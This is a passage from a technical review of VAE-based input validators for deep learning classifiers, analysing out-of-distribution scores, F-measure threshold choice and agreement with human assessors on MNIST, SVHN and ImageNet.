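Serrà et al. (2020) offer a rival explanation in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They argue that the likelihood depends too heavily on an image's complexity, and that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. House numbers on plain walls are simpler than photographs of animals, and a single-colour image is simpler still.

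*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes an experiment by Serrà et al. that supports this. They repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels in random static, then enlarged the result to its original size. The images became simpler at each step, and their likelihoods rose. But averaging four independent pixels also divides their variance by four, so unless they restored the contrast afterwards, the result supports Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation equally well.

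Their remedy is to correct the likelihood by the compressed size:

$$S(x) = -\ell_M(x) - L(x)$$

Here $-\ell_M(x)$ is the number of bits per dimension under the model, $L(x)$ is the number that a general-purpose image compressor needs, and a high $S$ marks an image as OOD. Suppose the compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.2 for a house number. These two figures are invented, but the model's averages of 3.46 and 2.39 are real. The photograph scores −1.04 because the model uses about one bit per dimension fewer than the compressor, and the house number scores 0.19 because the model uses slightly more.

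The correction works well on the standard pairs. With Glow, its AUROC was 0.998 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.950 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Havtorn and colleagues also tested it on the CIFAR-10 pair with their hierarchical VAE. Its AUROC was 0.833, slightly better than the 0.811 they got with their own score on the same model.

Havtorn and colleagues object that no single compressor suits every kind of unfamiliar image, so choosing one assumes something about which images the validator will encounter. They also note that the correction works less well when the likelihoods of nominal and unfamiliar images overlap, as they do for complex images like those in ImageNet and CelebA.

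The two accounts overlap. A general-purpose compressor exploits regularities between nearby pixels, so subtracting the compressed size also discounts low-level features. The accounts differ on images like the patchwork. Its parts have the texture of real photographs, so its compressed size should be similar to a photograph's, and the complexity correction would leave its score about the same. A score that measures whether the details follow from the high-level codes might reject it. This is a prediction, since neither group tested such images.

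### From likelihood to reconstruction

DAIV and SelfOracle do not use the likelihood, so these findings apply to them only if reconstruction scores behave the same way. They mostly do for a VAE with a single code. Yoon and colleagues used the same VAEs to score the same images by both reconstruction error and likelihood. The table gives the AUROCs for 32 × 32 pixel images.

| Nominal data | Unfamiliar images | Reconstruction error | Likelihood |
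|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.662 | 0.684 |
| ImageNet | Plain grey | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | CelebA | 0.501 | 0.545 |

The two scores never differ by more than 0.05. The likelihood includes the penalty for unusual codes that DAIV and SelfOracle leave out, so adding that penalty would probably not have prevented their failure on ImageNet. This small difference also suggests that the failure comes largely from the reconstruction term.

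Some of this evidence applies less well to ordinary VAEs. Nalisnick and colleagues' formula is for a model without a reconstruction step. Havtorn and colleagues' VAE rebuilt unfamiliar digits well partly because its lowest code has twice as many numbers as the image has pixels, and the lowest code in their model for colour images is more than ten times the size of the image. An ordinary VAE's short code may be too small to hold all the details of a photograph. An ordinary VAE also can't use Havtorn and colleagues' remedy, because it has no higher codes from which to predict the lower ones.

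### Rebuilding everything well or blurring everything equally

Riccio and Tonella found that DAIV's scores for ImageNet and CelebA overlapped substantially, and they concluded that the VAE reconstructs both well. But a VAE whose latent code is too small for photographs could also cause this overlap, because it may blur every image and so produce large errors for nominal and invalid images alike.

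Suppose one VAE has an average error of 0.001 on both ImageNet photographs and the patchwork, while another has an average error of 0.02 on both. Both validators accept the patchwork, so comparing scores with the threshold cannot show which VAE is in use. Riccio and Tonella did not run an experiment that separates the two cases.

If the VAE reconstructs all images well, its developer should penalise good reconstruction of non-nominal images or discount low-level features. If it blurs all images, it has not learned enough about photographs, and the natural next step is a larger network or latent code, though the VAE may then reconstruct anomalous images well too.

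Yoon and colleagues' results are inconclusive. Their ImageNet VAE separated random noise from photographs perfectly, so it did not rebuild every image well. However, its other results are roughly what a simple blur would produce. Blurring removes nothing from a plain grey square, little from a smooth house number, more from a photograph and almost everything from random noise, so the errors would rise in the same order even though a blur learns nothing from the training data.

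A suitable measurement would therefore compare the VAE with a blur:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{\|x - b(x)\|^2}$$

Here $x'$ is the VAE's reconstruction of $x$, and $b(x)$ is a blurred copy of $x$. For a fair comparison, $b$ could shrink the image until it has about as many pixel values as the VAE's code has numbers, then enlarge it again. A ratio near 1 means the VAE does no better than the blur, and a ratio near 0 means it restores detail that the blur loses.

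In the strip example, blurring (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) by averaging each pair of pixels gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3), with an error of 0.025. The autoencoder that has learned three patterns has an error of 0.0025, so the ratio of its error to the blurring error is 0.1. Halving the contrast of the strip divides both errors by four and leaves the ratio at 0.1. Unlike the raw error, the ratio therefore does not favor faded images.

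| Ratio for ImageNet photographs | Ratio for faces and patchworks | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The VAE rebuilds detail in all of them, as Riccio and Tonella believe |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The VAE blurs all of them |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The VAE has learned something specific to ImageNet, and the raw error hid it |

For DAIV, the calculation should use the mean of the decoder's output, because the predicted spreads can give good and bad reconstructions similar scores. Plain images need separate treatment because a blur reproduces them exactly, which would make the ratio's denominator zero. Adding shuffled photographs to the test would show whether the VAE uses the arrangement of an image's parts. If the ratio is near 0 for the originals and stays there after shuffling, the VAE is working patch by patch.

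## The anomalous dataset and the threshold

If a VAE reconstructs faces as well as it reconstructs other photographs, its scores for the two overlap. DAIV must still choose a threshold among those scores, and its method can then accept every image or reject every image, depending on which class the developer uses to calculate the F-measure.

### Three rules for choosing the anomalous images

Dola and colleagues require the anomalous images to have the same dimensions as the nominal ones but to show different categories of things. They require different categories because they expect unrelated images to score low, as they did for Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothing have nothing to do with digits.

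The second rule concerns what the images show, but the score depends on their pixels. MNIST and SVHN both show the digits 0 to 9, but MNIST's white strokes on black look very different from SVHN's photographs of house numbers. Two datasets with no category in common can still contain the same edges, colours and textures.

Riccio and Tonella ran into this problem when they applied DAIV to ImageNet, which Dola and colleagues had not used. They followed the two rules and chose CelebA. They resized the faces to ImageNet's dimensions, which satisfied the first rule. CelebA also meets the second, since ImageNet has no class for faces, although a few of its classes, such as bridegroom and baseball player, show people.

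The scores overlapped anyway, because both collections consist of real-world photographs with similar low-level features. Riccio and Tonella therefore add a third rule, that the anomalous images should contain different features from the nominal ones. They acknowledge that this may be difficult when the nominal dataset is feature-rich.

The anomalous images are useful only if they contain features that the nominal images lack. Merely having fewer features doesn't help. CelebA has less variety than ImageNet, and plain grey images have almost no variety, yet Yoon, Noh and Park's VAE usually rebuilt grey images better than ImageNet photographs. As the nominal dataset becomes more varied, fewer image collections contain features it lacks.

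In practice, a developer checks the third rule by scoring both datasets and seeing whether the scores separate, since reading the two lists of categories isn't enough. Following the rule then means choosing anomalous images that the VAE already rebuilds badly, and the developer learns little from a threshold set on them about invalid images that the VAE rebuilds well.

### The F-measure when the scores overlap completely

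In the extreme case, the scores have the same distribution on both datasets, so any threshold accepts the same share, $a$, of the nominal and anomalous images. Let each dataset contain $n$ images.

If "valid" is the target class, precision is the share of accepted images that are nominal, and recall is the share of nominal images that the validator accepts:

$$P = \frac{an}{an + an} = 0.5, \qquad R = a, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{a}{0.5 + a}$$

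This rises steadily with $a$ and reaches its maximum of 0.67 at $a = 1$, so the best threshold accepts everything.

If "invalid" is the target class, precision and recall refer to rejected images. The validator rejects a share $r = 1 - a$ of each dataset, and the same calculation gives $F = r/(0.5 + r)$. The maximum is again 0.67, but it occurs at $r = 1$, so the threshold that maximizes $F$ rejects every image.

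| Share of images accepted | F-measure, "valid" as target | F-measure, "invalid" as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0 |

The same scores from the same VAE therefore produce opposite validators. The reason is that the F-measure gives no credit for correct decisions about the other class. If $T$ images belong to the target class and the program selects $S$ images, $C$ of them correctly, then

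$$F = \frac{2C}{T + S}$$

Selecting one more image that belongs to the target class with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the expected numerator of $F$ and 1 to its denominator, which raises $F$ whenever $p > F/2$. When the scores overlap completely, every image has $p = 0.5$ and $F/2$ is at most 0.33, so selecting another image always raises $F$.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves a closely related theorem. If a classifier gives every example the same score, assigning every example to the target class maximizes the expected F-measure, however rare that class is.

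The F-measure that a useless score can reach also depends on the relative sizes of the datasets. If a share $\pi$ of all the images belongs to the target class, assigning every image to that class gives $F = 2\pi/(1+\pi)$. With ten nominal images for every anomalous one and "valid" as the target, a validator that accepts everything has an F-measure of 0.95, which might well convince a developer that it works.

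### Partial overlap

Riccio and Tonella describe the overlap between ImageNet and CelebA as substantial, which is weaker than complete. The next table shows the effect of partial overlap. It assumes two datasets of equal size whose scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and it gives the share of each dataset accepted by the threshold that maximizes the F-measure. The gap is the difference between the two mean scores, in standard deviations.

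| Gap | "Valid" as target: nominal accepted | "Valid" as target: anomalous accepted | "Invalid" as target: nominal accepted | "Invalid" as target: anomalous accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| 1 | 86% | 53% | 47% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 87% | 13% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of target class hardly matters when the datasets separate well, as digits and clothing do. It starts to matter when the gap between the datasets is about two standard deviations, and at half a standard deviation it affects the result more than anything the VAE has learned.

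### The target class in the two studies

The wording of the 2021 paper suggests that "invalid" was the target class, because Dola and colleagues use "false positives" for valid images that DAIV rejected. Their published numbers support this reading. The table recalculates the F-measures for SVHN in both ways, from the error rates and the sizes of the two test sets:

| Model | F-measure in the paper | Recalculated, "invalid" as target | Recalculated, "valid" as target |
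|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With that target class and completely overlapping scores, DAIV should have rejected everything on ImageNet. Instead, it accepted all 80 generated images, which is consistent with "valid" being the target class. Riccio and Tonella count "valid" as the positive class when they measure agreement between validators and people, but they do not state in the paper which class they used to set the threshold. The threshold code in their replication package would show which one they used.

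Another possible explanation is that all the ImageNet tests started from a single class, pizza, which the VAE may rebuild better than most photographs. The generated images could then pass even a fairly strict threshold. However, a threshold that rejected almost every photograph would be unlikely to accept 80 images out of 80, so "valid" as the target is the simpler explanation.

The target class can explain the direction of DAIV's failure, but the underlying problem is the score. SelfOracle accepted the same 80 images without using an anomalous dataset or an F-measure.

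### Anomalies far from the nominal data and near to it

Replacing CelebA with images that look less like photographs would reduce the overlap but make the anomalous dataset less informative. Random noise is an extreme example. Yoon, Noh and Park's VAE separated noise from small ImageNet photographs perfectly, so a threshold set on noise could reach an F-measure of 1 with either target class.

To see why this is not enough, suppose the photographs score between 60 and 100 and the noise between 0 and 10. Every threshold above 10 and up to 60 gives an F-measure of 1, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If an incoherent patchwork of textures scores 40, whether it passes depends on which of these thresholds the program keeps. If it scores 80, it passes under all of them.

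Anomalous images that resemble the nominal ones, such as patchworks or badly distorted photographs, would better show where the valid images end. But their scores are likely to overlap with the nominal scores, and choosing the threshold by F-measure then pushes it towards one extreme. Distant anomalies separate cleanly from the nominal images, but they do not test the VAE near the border.

If the two datasets are the same size and the highest F-measure is close to 0.67, the developer knows that the score can't separate them. Riccio and Tonella report the overlap for ImageNet and CelebA but not the F-measure, which would have shown this problem before they ran any test generator.

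Research on other OOD detectors has a similar weakness. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each OOD dataset. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 might have one threshold for SVHN and another for CIFAR-100, although a deployed system needs a single threshold for all inputs. DAIV uses a single threshold, but Dola and colleagues published F-measures only for the dataset they used to choose it.

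In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue that a detector may encounter outliers unlike those used to build it. They propose an evaluation with three datasets: nominal images, outliers for tuning the detector, and different outliers for measuring its performance. For DAIV on MNIST, this would mean setting the threshold on images of clothing and then counting errors on, say, handwritten letters.

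### House numbers and CIFAR-10

SVHN and its anomalous dataset, CIFAR-10, are more alike than digits and clothing are, since both consist of small colour photographs. Riccio and Tonella ran both validators on 100 house-number images from DeepXplore. DAIV accepted 51 and SelfOracle accepted 99.

Riccio and Tonella explain that nearly all of these images have characteristics found in 99.99% of the training images, while DAIV classified about half of them as more likely to belong to CIFAR-10. DAIV's result is less specific than this description suggests, because DAIV only compares an image's fidelity with a threshold. A rejected house number has a fidelity typical of CIFAR-10 images but need not look like an animal or a vehicle.

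Two people assessed the 100 images, and their verdicts show what DAIV gained by being stricter. They agreed on 68 images, judging 52 valid and 16 invalid.

| Validator | Valid images rejected (of 52) | Invalid images rejected (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 31 | 10 |
| SelfOracle | 1 | 0 |

DAIV rejected 60% of the valid images and 63% of the invalid ones, so its decisions were almost unrelated to human judgments. SelfOracle accepted nearly all the valid images but rejected none of the invalid ones. Sixteen invalid images is a small sample, but these results show no sign that either validator can distinguish the two groups.

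The thresholds probably contributed to the disagreement. In 2021, DAIV's SVHN threshold rejected 2.4% of the nominal images, 240 times the rate that Riccio and Tonella set for SelfOracle. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the validators also use different scores, and Riccio and Tonella attribute the disagreement mainly to the different ways they trained the two VAEs. Applying both threshold rules to the scores of one VAE would show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

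### How much a better threshold could gain

Moving a threshold helps only if most valid images score better than most invalid ones. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) give enough detail in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* to check this for DAIV on MNIST. They generated 500 digits, 100 with each of DeepXplore's three alterations, 100 with DLFuzz and 100 with Sinvad. Human assessors judged 419 of them valid, with a third person deciding when two disagreed.

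DAIV rejected 176 of the 419 valid images, mostly digits with a covered patch or faint noise. It accepted 71 of the 81 invalid ones, mostly blurred digits from Sinvad. Each of those 71 invalid images therefore had higher fidelity than any of the 176 valid images it rejected.

A more lenient threshold would still accept all 71 invalid images, and a stricter one would still reject all 176 valid images, so every threshold makes at least 71 errors. A validator that accepts everything makes 81, so even the best threshold could make at most ten fewer errors on the 500 images.

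Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for another validator, based on PixelCNN++, without using any anomalous images. They chose the value that accepts 95% of the nominal test images. This validator agreed with people on 49% of the digits, compared with 51% for DAIV. It rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's images, although people judged 92 of them valid.

### SelfOracle's gamma curve

SelfOracle sets its threshold without anomalous images, by fitting a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on nominal images. Riccio and Tonella chose a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and at that rate the threshold depends on how much those errors vary.

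For a gamma curve, the ratio of the threshold to the mean error depends only on the false-alarm rate and the relative spread $c$, the standard deviation of the errors divided by their mean. The curve's shape parameter is $1/c^2$, so a relative spread of 0.5 gives a shape of 4, and a relative spread of 0.1 gives a shape of 100.

| Relative spread of nominal errors | Shape parameter | Threshold at 1 in 100 | Threshold at 1 in 10,000 |
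|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.25 × mean | 1.42 × mean |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.67 × mean | 2.21 × mean |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.51 × mean | 3.98 × mean |
| 1 | 1 | 4.61 × mean | 9.21 × mean |

At the same false-alarm rate, SelfOracle sets a higher threshold when reconstruction errors on nominal images vary more. It rejects an image with one and a half times the average error if all nominal images are about equally hard to reconstruct, but accepts one with more than three times the average error if the nominal errors vary by half their mean.

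Photographs of many kinds of object probably belong near the bottom of the table, because a clear sky is much easier to reconstruct than a forest. Riccio and Tonella do not report the spread for ImageNet.

A loose threshold can make the validator accept an image that the VAE has failed to rebuild at all. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and nominal photographs have an average error of 0.02 with a relative spread of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.08. When the VAE returns a blank picture with the original's average brightness, the error equals the variance of the original's pixel values. For a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the error is 0.0625, which is below the threshold, so SelfOracle accepts the photograph.

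The very low rate also makes the result depend heavily on the fitted curve. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so only about six should have errors beyond a threshold set at a rate of 1 in 10,000. With so few images, the developer can hardly check whether the curve fits in the region that determines the threshold.

*DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) and Riccio and Tonella's earlier benchmark both report setting SelfOracle's rate to 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), although *DeepNaqqal* describes its rate as a hundred times smaller than the benchmark's. Both studies also report accuracies of 16% for DeepXplore's digits and 75% for its house numbers, so the thresholds were probably identical.

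### Several anomalous datasets, or synthetic ones

Maryam and colleagues still used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA to set DAIV's thresholds three years after Riccio and Tonella identified the problem with CelebA. Combining several anomalous datasets instead helps less than it might seem, because the F-measure averages over them.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of nominal photographs and anomalous images. Half of the anomalous images are noise, which always scores below the photographs, and the other half are faces, whose scores overlap completely with those of the photographs. With "valid" as the target class, the best threshold rejects the noise and accepts everything else. The F-measure rises from 0.67, its value when every image is accepted, to 0.8, but the validator still accepts every face. A developer would notice this only by counting the errors on each dataset separately.

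The larger gains in OOD detection have come from using anomalous images during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that training detectors against an auxiliary set of outliers made them better at detecting kinds of outlier not in that set. The method also reduced the tendency of generative models trained on CIFAR-10 to assign higher likelihoods to house numbers. Unlike DAIV's use of anomalous images, outlier exposure can correct the order in which a detector ranks images, because it changes the scores.

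*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) tested how varied the training outliers need to be. In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 class served in turn as the nominal data, and the training outliers came from randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes. Detection improved with more outlier classes, but a single class already gave good results. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images of things other than cars, even though the test images included no beavers.

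This is encouraging for developers with only one anomalous dataset. However, it applies to networks that learn features from the outliers, so it is not evidence that one dataset is enough to choose a threshold on a fixed score.

If no anomalous images are available, misclassified nominal images may substitute for them. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) tested this with a classifier that also outputs a confidence value. The threshold that best separated correctly from incorrectly classified images was close to the best threshold for OOD images, though always somewhat stricter. The method probably does not transfer to DAIV or SelfOracle, because a VAE trained without labels may reconstruct a misclassified image as well as any other.

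Developers can also search for difficult anomalies instead of collecting them. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) use a generative model to produce plausible outliers and a random search to find those that a detector most confidently accepts as in-distribution. They designed the method to compare detectors, and it exposed weaknesses in leading detectors that earlier tests had missed.

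The same search could test a proposed threshold for a VAE-based validator. The developer would look for the highest-scoring images that people judge invalid, then calculate how many nominal images a threshold above those scores would reject. If it would reject most of them, no choice of anomalous dataset will make the threshold work. People need to judge the images because one that the generator produces as an outlier may be a valid input.

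## How the validators' verdicts compare with human judgement

A validator rejects images according to a threshold, and human judgement is needed to check whether it rejected the right ones. Riccio and Tonella gave the same generated images to DAIV, SelfOracle and human assessors, and reported that the validators agreed with the assessors in 78% of cases. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them in 88%.

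### How the study worked

The images came from five test input generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Each generated 100 images for an MNIST classifier and 100 for an SVHN classifier. All except DeepJanus also generated 20 for an ImageNet classifier, for a total of 1,080 images. The generators had no time limit, because the study measured validity rather than speed. The images were meant to show a 5 for MNIST and SVHN and a pizza for ImageNet, and the classifiers misclassified all of them.

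Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and added an image with an obvious answer to each survey to catch careless workers. For the digit datasets, an assessor chose one of the ten digits or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". For ImageNet, the options were the expected class, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object.

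Two people assessed each image. An image counted as valid if both gave it a label and invalid if both said that it showed nothing from the domain. Riccio and Tonella dropped the 166 images on which the two disagreed, 134 of them house numbers, which left 914. They describe the agreement as being on validity, so an image that one person read as a 1 and the other as a 7 would apparently count as valid, although it is doubtful whether anyone could label it with confidence.

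The assessors' answers also showed whether a valid image still had its original label. On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images did, averaged over the generators. The comparison below covers only validity.

### The 78% figure and the accept-everything baseline

Riccio and Tonella arrived at the 78% by calculating each validator's accuracy for each generator, averaging the results within each dataset, and then averaging across datasets and validators. DAIV averaged 75% and SelfOracle 82%. Their conference slides report these two figures and also show that people judged 88% of the images valid. A validator that accepted every image would therefore have been 88% accurate.

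Pooling the images gives similar results. Riccio and Tonella publish counts for each generator but not totals, so the totals in the next table are sums of those counts.

| Dataset | Images with an agreed verdict | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 478 | 96% | 67% | 83% |
| SVHN | 366 | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| ImageNet | 70 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| All three | 914 | 90% | 70% | 81% |

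Neither validator was more accurate on any dataset than a baseline that accepts every image. A validator beats this baseline only if more than half of its rejections are correct, because each correct rejection adds one right answer and each wrong rejection removes one. Only 40 of DAIV's 256 rejections and 29 of SelfOracle's 136 rejections were correct. SelfOracle was more accurate than DAIV mainly because it rejected fewer images.

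Accuracy may be the wrong measure for a tester, who can generate more images and may not mind losing valid ones. Such a tester cares about the share of valid images among those the validator accepts. Before filtering, 89.6% of the 914 images were valid. After filtering, the share was 91.6% with DAIV and 91.5% with SelfOracle. DAIV rejected 216 of the 819 valid images for this gain of two percentage points. On MNIST, filtering lowered the share slightly, from 96.0% to 94.4% with DAIV.

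Much of the 78% agreement would also arise by chance. The validators accepted 84% of the images on average, according to Riccio and Tonella's abstract from a May 2023 software engineering conference. A program that accepted 84% of images at random would agree with people about $0.84 \times 0.88 + 0.16 \times 0.12 = 76\%$ of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

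$p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side accepts an image. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 914 images it is 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle. Two people who judged altered photographs of power-line equipment for *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* reached a kappa of 0.69 after about three hours of training. Their task was different, but it also included difficult images, whereas the validators were scored only on images on which two people had already agreed.

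Riccio and Tonella also used Fisher's exact test to compare the number of images that people judged valid with the number that a validator accepted. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Riccio and Tonella treated the two numbers as matching if the difference was small and not statistically significant. The test compares totals rather than verdicts on individual images. If people judged ten images in a hundred invalid and a validator rejected ten different ones, the totals would match even though the verdicts differed on 20 images.

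### ImageNet: no rejections

Both validators accepted all 80 ImageNet images. The assessors agreed on 70 of them, judging 64 valid and 6 invalid. Since the validators accepted every image, their accuracy is the share of these 70 that were valid, or 91%. The published figure is 87% because it averages the accuracies for the four generators, which were 90%, 100%, 60% and 100%. This average gives Sinvad's ten agreed images as much weight as the 20 from each of the other generators.

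All the evidence about rejecting invalid ImageNet images comes from those six, four made by Sinvad and two by DeepXplore. Six images are too few for a precise estimate. A validator with a 46% chance of rejecting each invalid image would still accept all six about 2.5% of the time, because $0.54^6 \approx 0.025$. The 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate therefore runs from 0% to about 46%. This interval assumes that the six images are independent, but images made by the same tool from the same class may not be.

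The ten images dropped because the assessors disagreed all came from Sinvad and made up half of its 20 images. An image hardly meets the definition of validity if one person sees an object in it and another sees none. If these ten count as invalid, the validators accepted all 16 invalid images. Their accuracy falls to 80%, still equal to the baseline, and the upper limit on the rejection rate falls to about 21%.

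The study shows that the validators let invalid ImageNet images through, but it does not establish whether they would catch none of them or a substantial minority.

### MNIST: rejections of the wrong digits

The validators were no better at catching invalid images on MNIST, which has few low-level features. The next table shows the rejections on all three datasets, again summed across generators.

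| Dataset | Invalid images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle | Valid images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
| SVHN | 70 | 40 | 29 | 296 | 78 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

DAIV rejected 138 valid digits and none of the 19 invalid ones. With so few invalid digits, the upper limit on the rate at which it rejects them is about 18%, so this result is stronger evidence of failure than the ImageNet result.

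DeepXplore made 18 of the 19 invalid digits. Of the 93 DeepXplore digits with an agreed human verdict, DAIV accepted all 18 invalid ones but only 10 of the 75 valid ones. SelfOracle also accepted all 18 invalid digits, and only 15 of the valid ones. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Reversing DAIV's verdicts would have matched the human verdicts on 83 of the 93 digits.

A likely reason is that the invalid digits were simple images, since DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost entirely white or black. MNIST images are mostly black, so a VAE trained on them should reconstruct an almost black image very well and a readable 5 on a grey background badly. Riccio and Tonella do not say how many of the 18 were almost entirely white or black. Their explanation, that the backgrounds were altered, covers only the wrongly rejected digits.

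Most of DAIV's wrong rejections fit that explanation, since 124 of the 138 were digits from the two tools that alter pixels. SelfOracle did better on DLFuzz's faint noise, although the published figures conflict. The listed acceptance rates imply that SelfOracle rejected 15 of DLFuzz's 100 digits, but the comparison with human assessors shows that it accepted all 99 on which they agreed. If the acceptance rates are right, SelfOracle's accuracy on MNIST is about three percentage points lower than in the table above.

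### SVHN: rejecting a generator

SVHN is the only dataset on which the validators seem to have detected invalid images. DAIV rejected 57% of the invalid house numbers and 26% of the valid ones, but most of this difference disappears when the images are separated by generator.

| Generator | Invalid images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle | Valid images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
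|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 16 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 31 | 1 |
| DLFuzz | 3 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Sinvad | 7 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature Perturbations | 14 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepJanus | 30 | 30 | 29 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

DAIV rejected every image from DeepJanus, 30 correctly and 46 wrongly. Its other ten correct rejections were of images from DeepXplore, where it rejected about the same share of valid and invalid images.

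DAIV showed almost no sign of separating valid from invalid images within each generator's output. It rejected more invalid images overall because it rejected most of the output of two generators, which happened to produce the most invalid house numbers. A tester could get nearly the same benefit by not using DeepJanus on house numbers. That would leave 290 images, 86% of them valid, compared with 88% of the images DAIV accepted.

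Across all three datasets, SelfOracle correctly rejected 29 images, all of them DeepJanus house numbers. It also rejected 61 images that people had judged valid. Without DeepJanus's house numbers, kappa is slightly below zero for both validators, meaning they agreed with people slightly less often than chance would predict.

The SVHN baseline is less certain than the others because the assessors disagreed about 134 of the 500 images. If all 134 count as invalid, the baseline of accepting every image is right 59% of the time, DAIV 58% and SelfOracle 60%, so the validators roughly equal the baseline instead of falling below it. SelfOracle's small lead comes from 24 disputed DeepJanus images, which it rejected along with nearly all the rest of that tool's output.

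### Is the failure special to feature-rich data?

Riccio and Tonella attribute the ImageNet result to the richness of the dataset, from which the VAEs learned enough low-level features to rebuild almost any image. The counts support a narrower claim, because the validators failed to catch invalid images on all three datasets, apart from the output of one or two generators on SVHN. This failure is therefore not specific to feature-rich data. ImageNet differs in that the validators rejected nothing at all. Richness may well affect how many images a validator rejects, but it can't explain why the digits they rejected on MNIST were the readable ones. Riccio and Tonella partly accept this, concluding that the validators showed limitations on simple datasets as well as rich ones.

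Even the absence of rejections on ImageNet is less distinctive than it seems, because DeepJanus, which supplied nearly all of SelfOracle's rejections on SVHN, made no ImageNet images. SelfOracle rejected one of the 290 agreed house numbers from the other four tools, and DAIV rejected one of the 222 from DLFuzz, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations. If DeepJanus could have made crude line drawings of pizzas, the validators might have rejected those too, making the ImageNet result more like SVHN's.

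The three datasets also differ in more than richness. The ImageNet experiment uses much larger images, a different VAE and a different anomalous dataset. Comparing three datasets cannot show which of these differences mattered.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a VAE reconstructs ImageNet photographs. They trained VAEs on four datasets to generate test images. To make each starting image, they encoded and decoded a real test image, then checked whether the classifier still recognised what it showed.

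| Dataset | Rebuilt images that the classifier still recognised (of 100) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 99% |
| SVHN | 66 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 86% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 | 75% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 | 75% |

The rebuilt photographs had evidently lost much of what the classifier needed. This makes it more likely that a VAE blurs all ImageNet images, valid and invalid, than that it rebuilds them all well. The evidence is indirect, because neither DAIV nor SelfOracle used this VAE, and a classifier may misclassify images with a slight blur that hardly changes the pixel error.

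Riccio and Tonella suggest training the validator on images with imperceptible noise added, so that it stops rejecting readable digits because of their backgrounds. On MNIST, this could at best remove all the wrong rejections. The validator would then accept everything, including the 19 invalid digits, and match the baseline of 96%. They also suggest adding information about meaning, possibly collected from people, which addresses the invalid images.

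Riccio and Tonella's results also suggest that changing how images are generated could make more of them valid, without changing the validator. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both generated ImageNet images with BigGAN. People judged all 20 of the Feature Perturbations images valid, but only 6 of Sinvad's 20 were agreed to be valid. Riccio and Tonella think this is probably because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range observed during training, and Sinvad does not. Maryam and colleagues put a similar limit on the codes they fed to their generators, and report that preliminary experiments confirmed it was essential for validity.

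### Limits of the 2023 study

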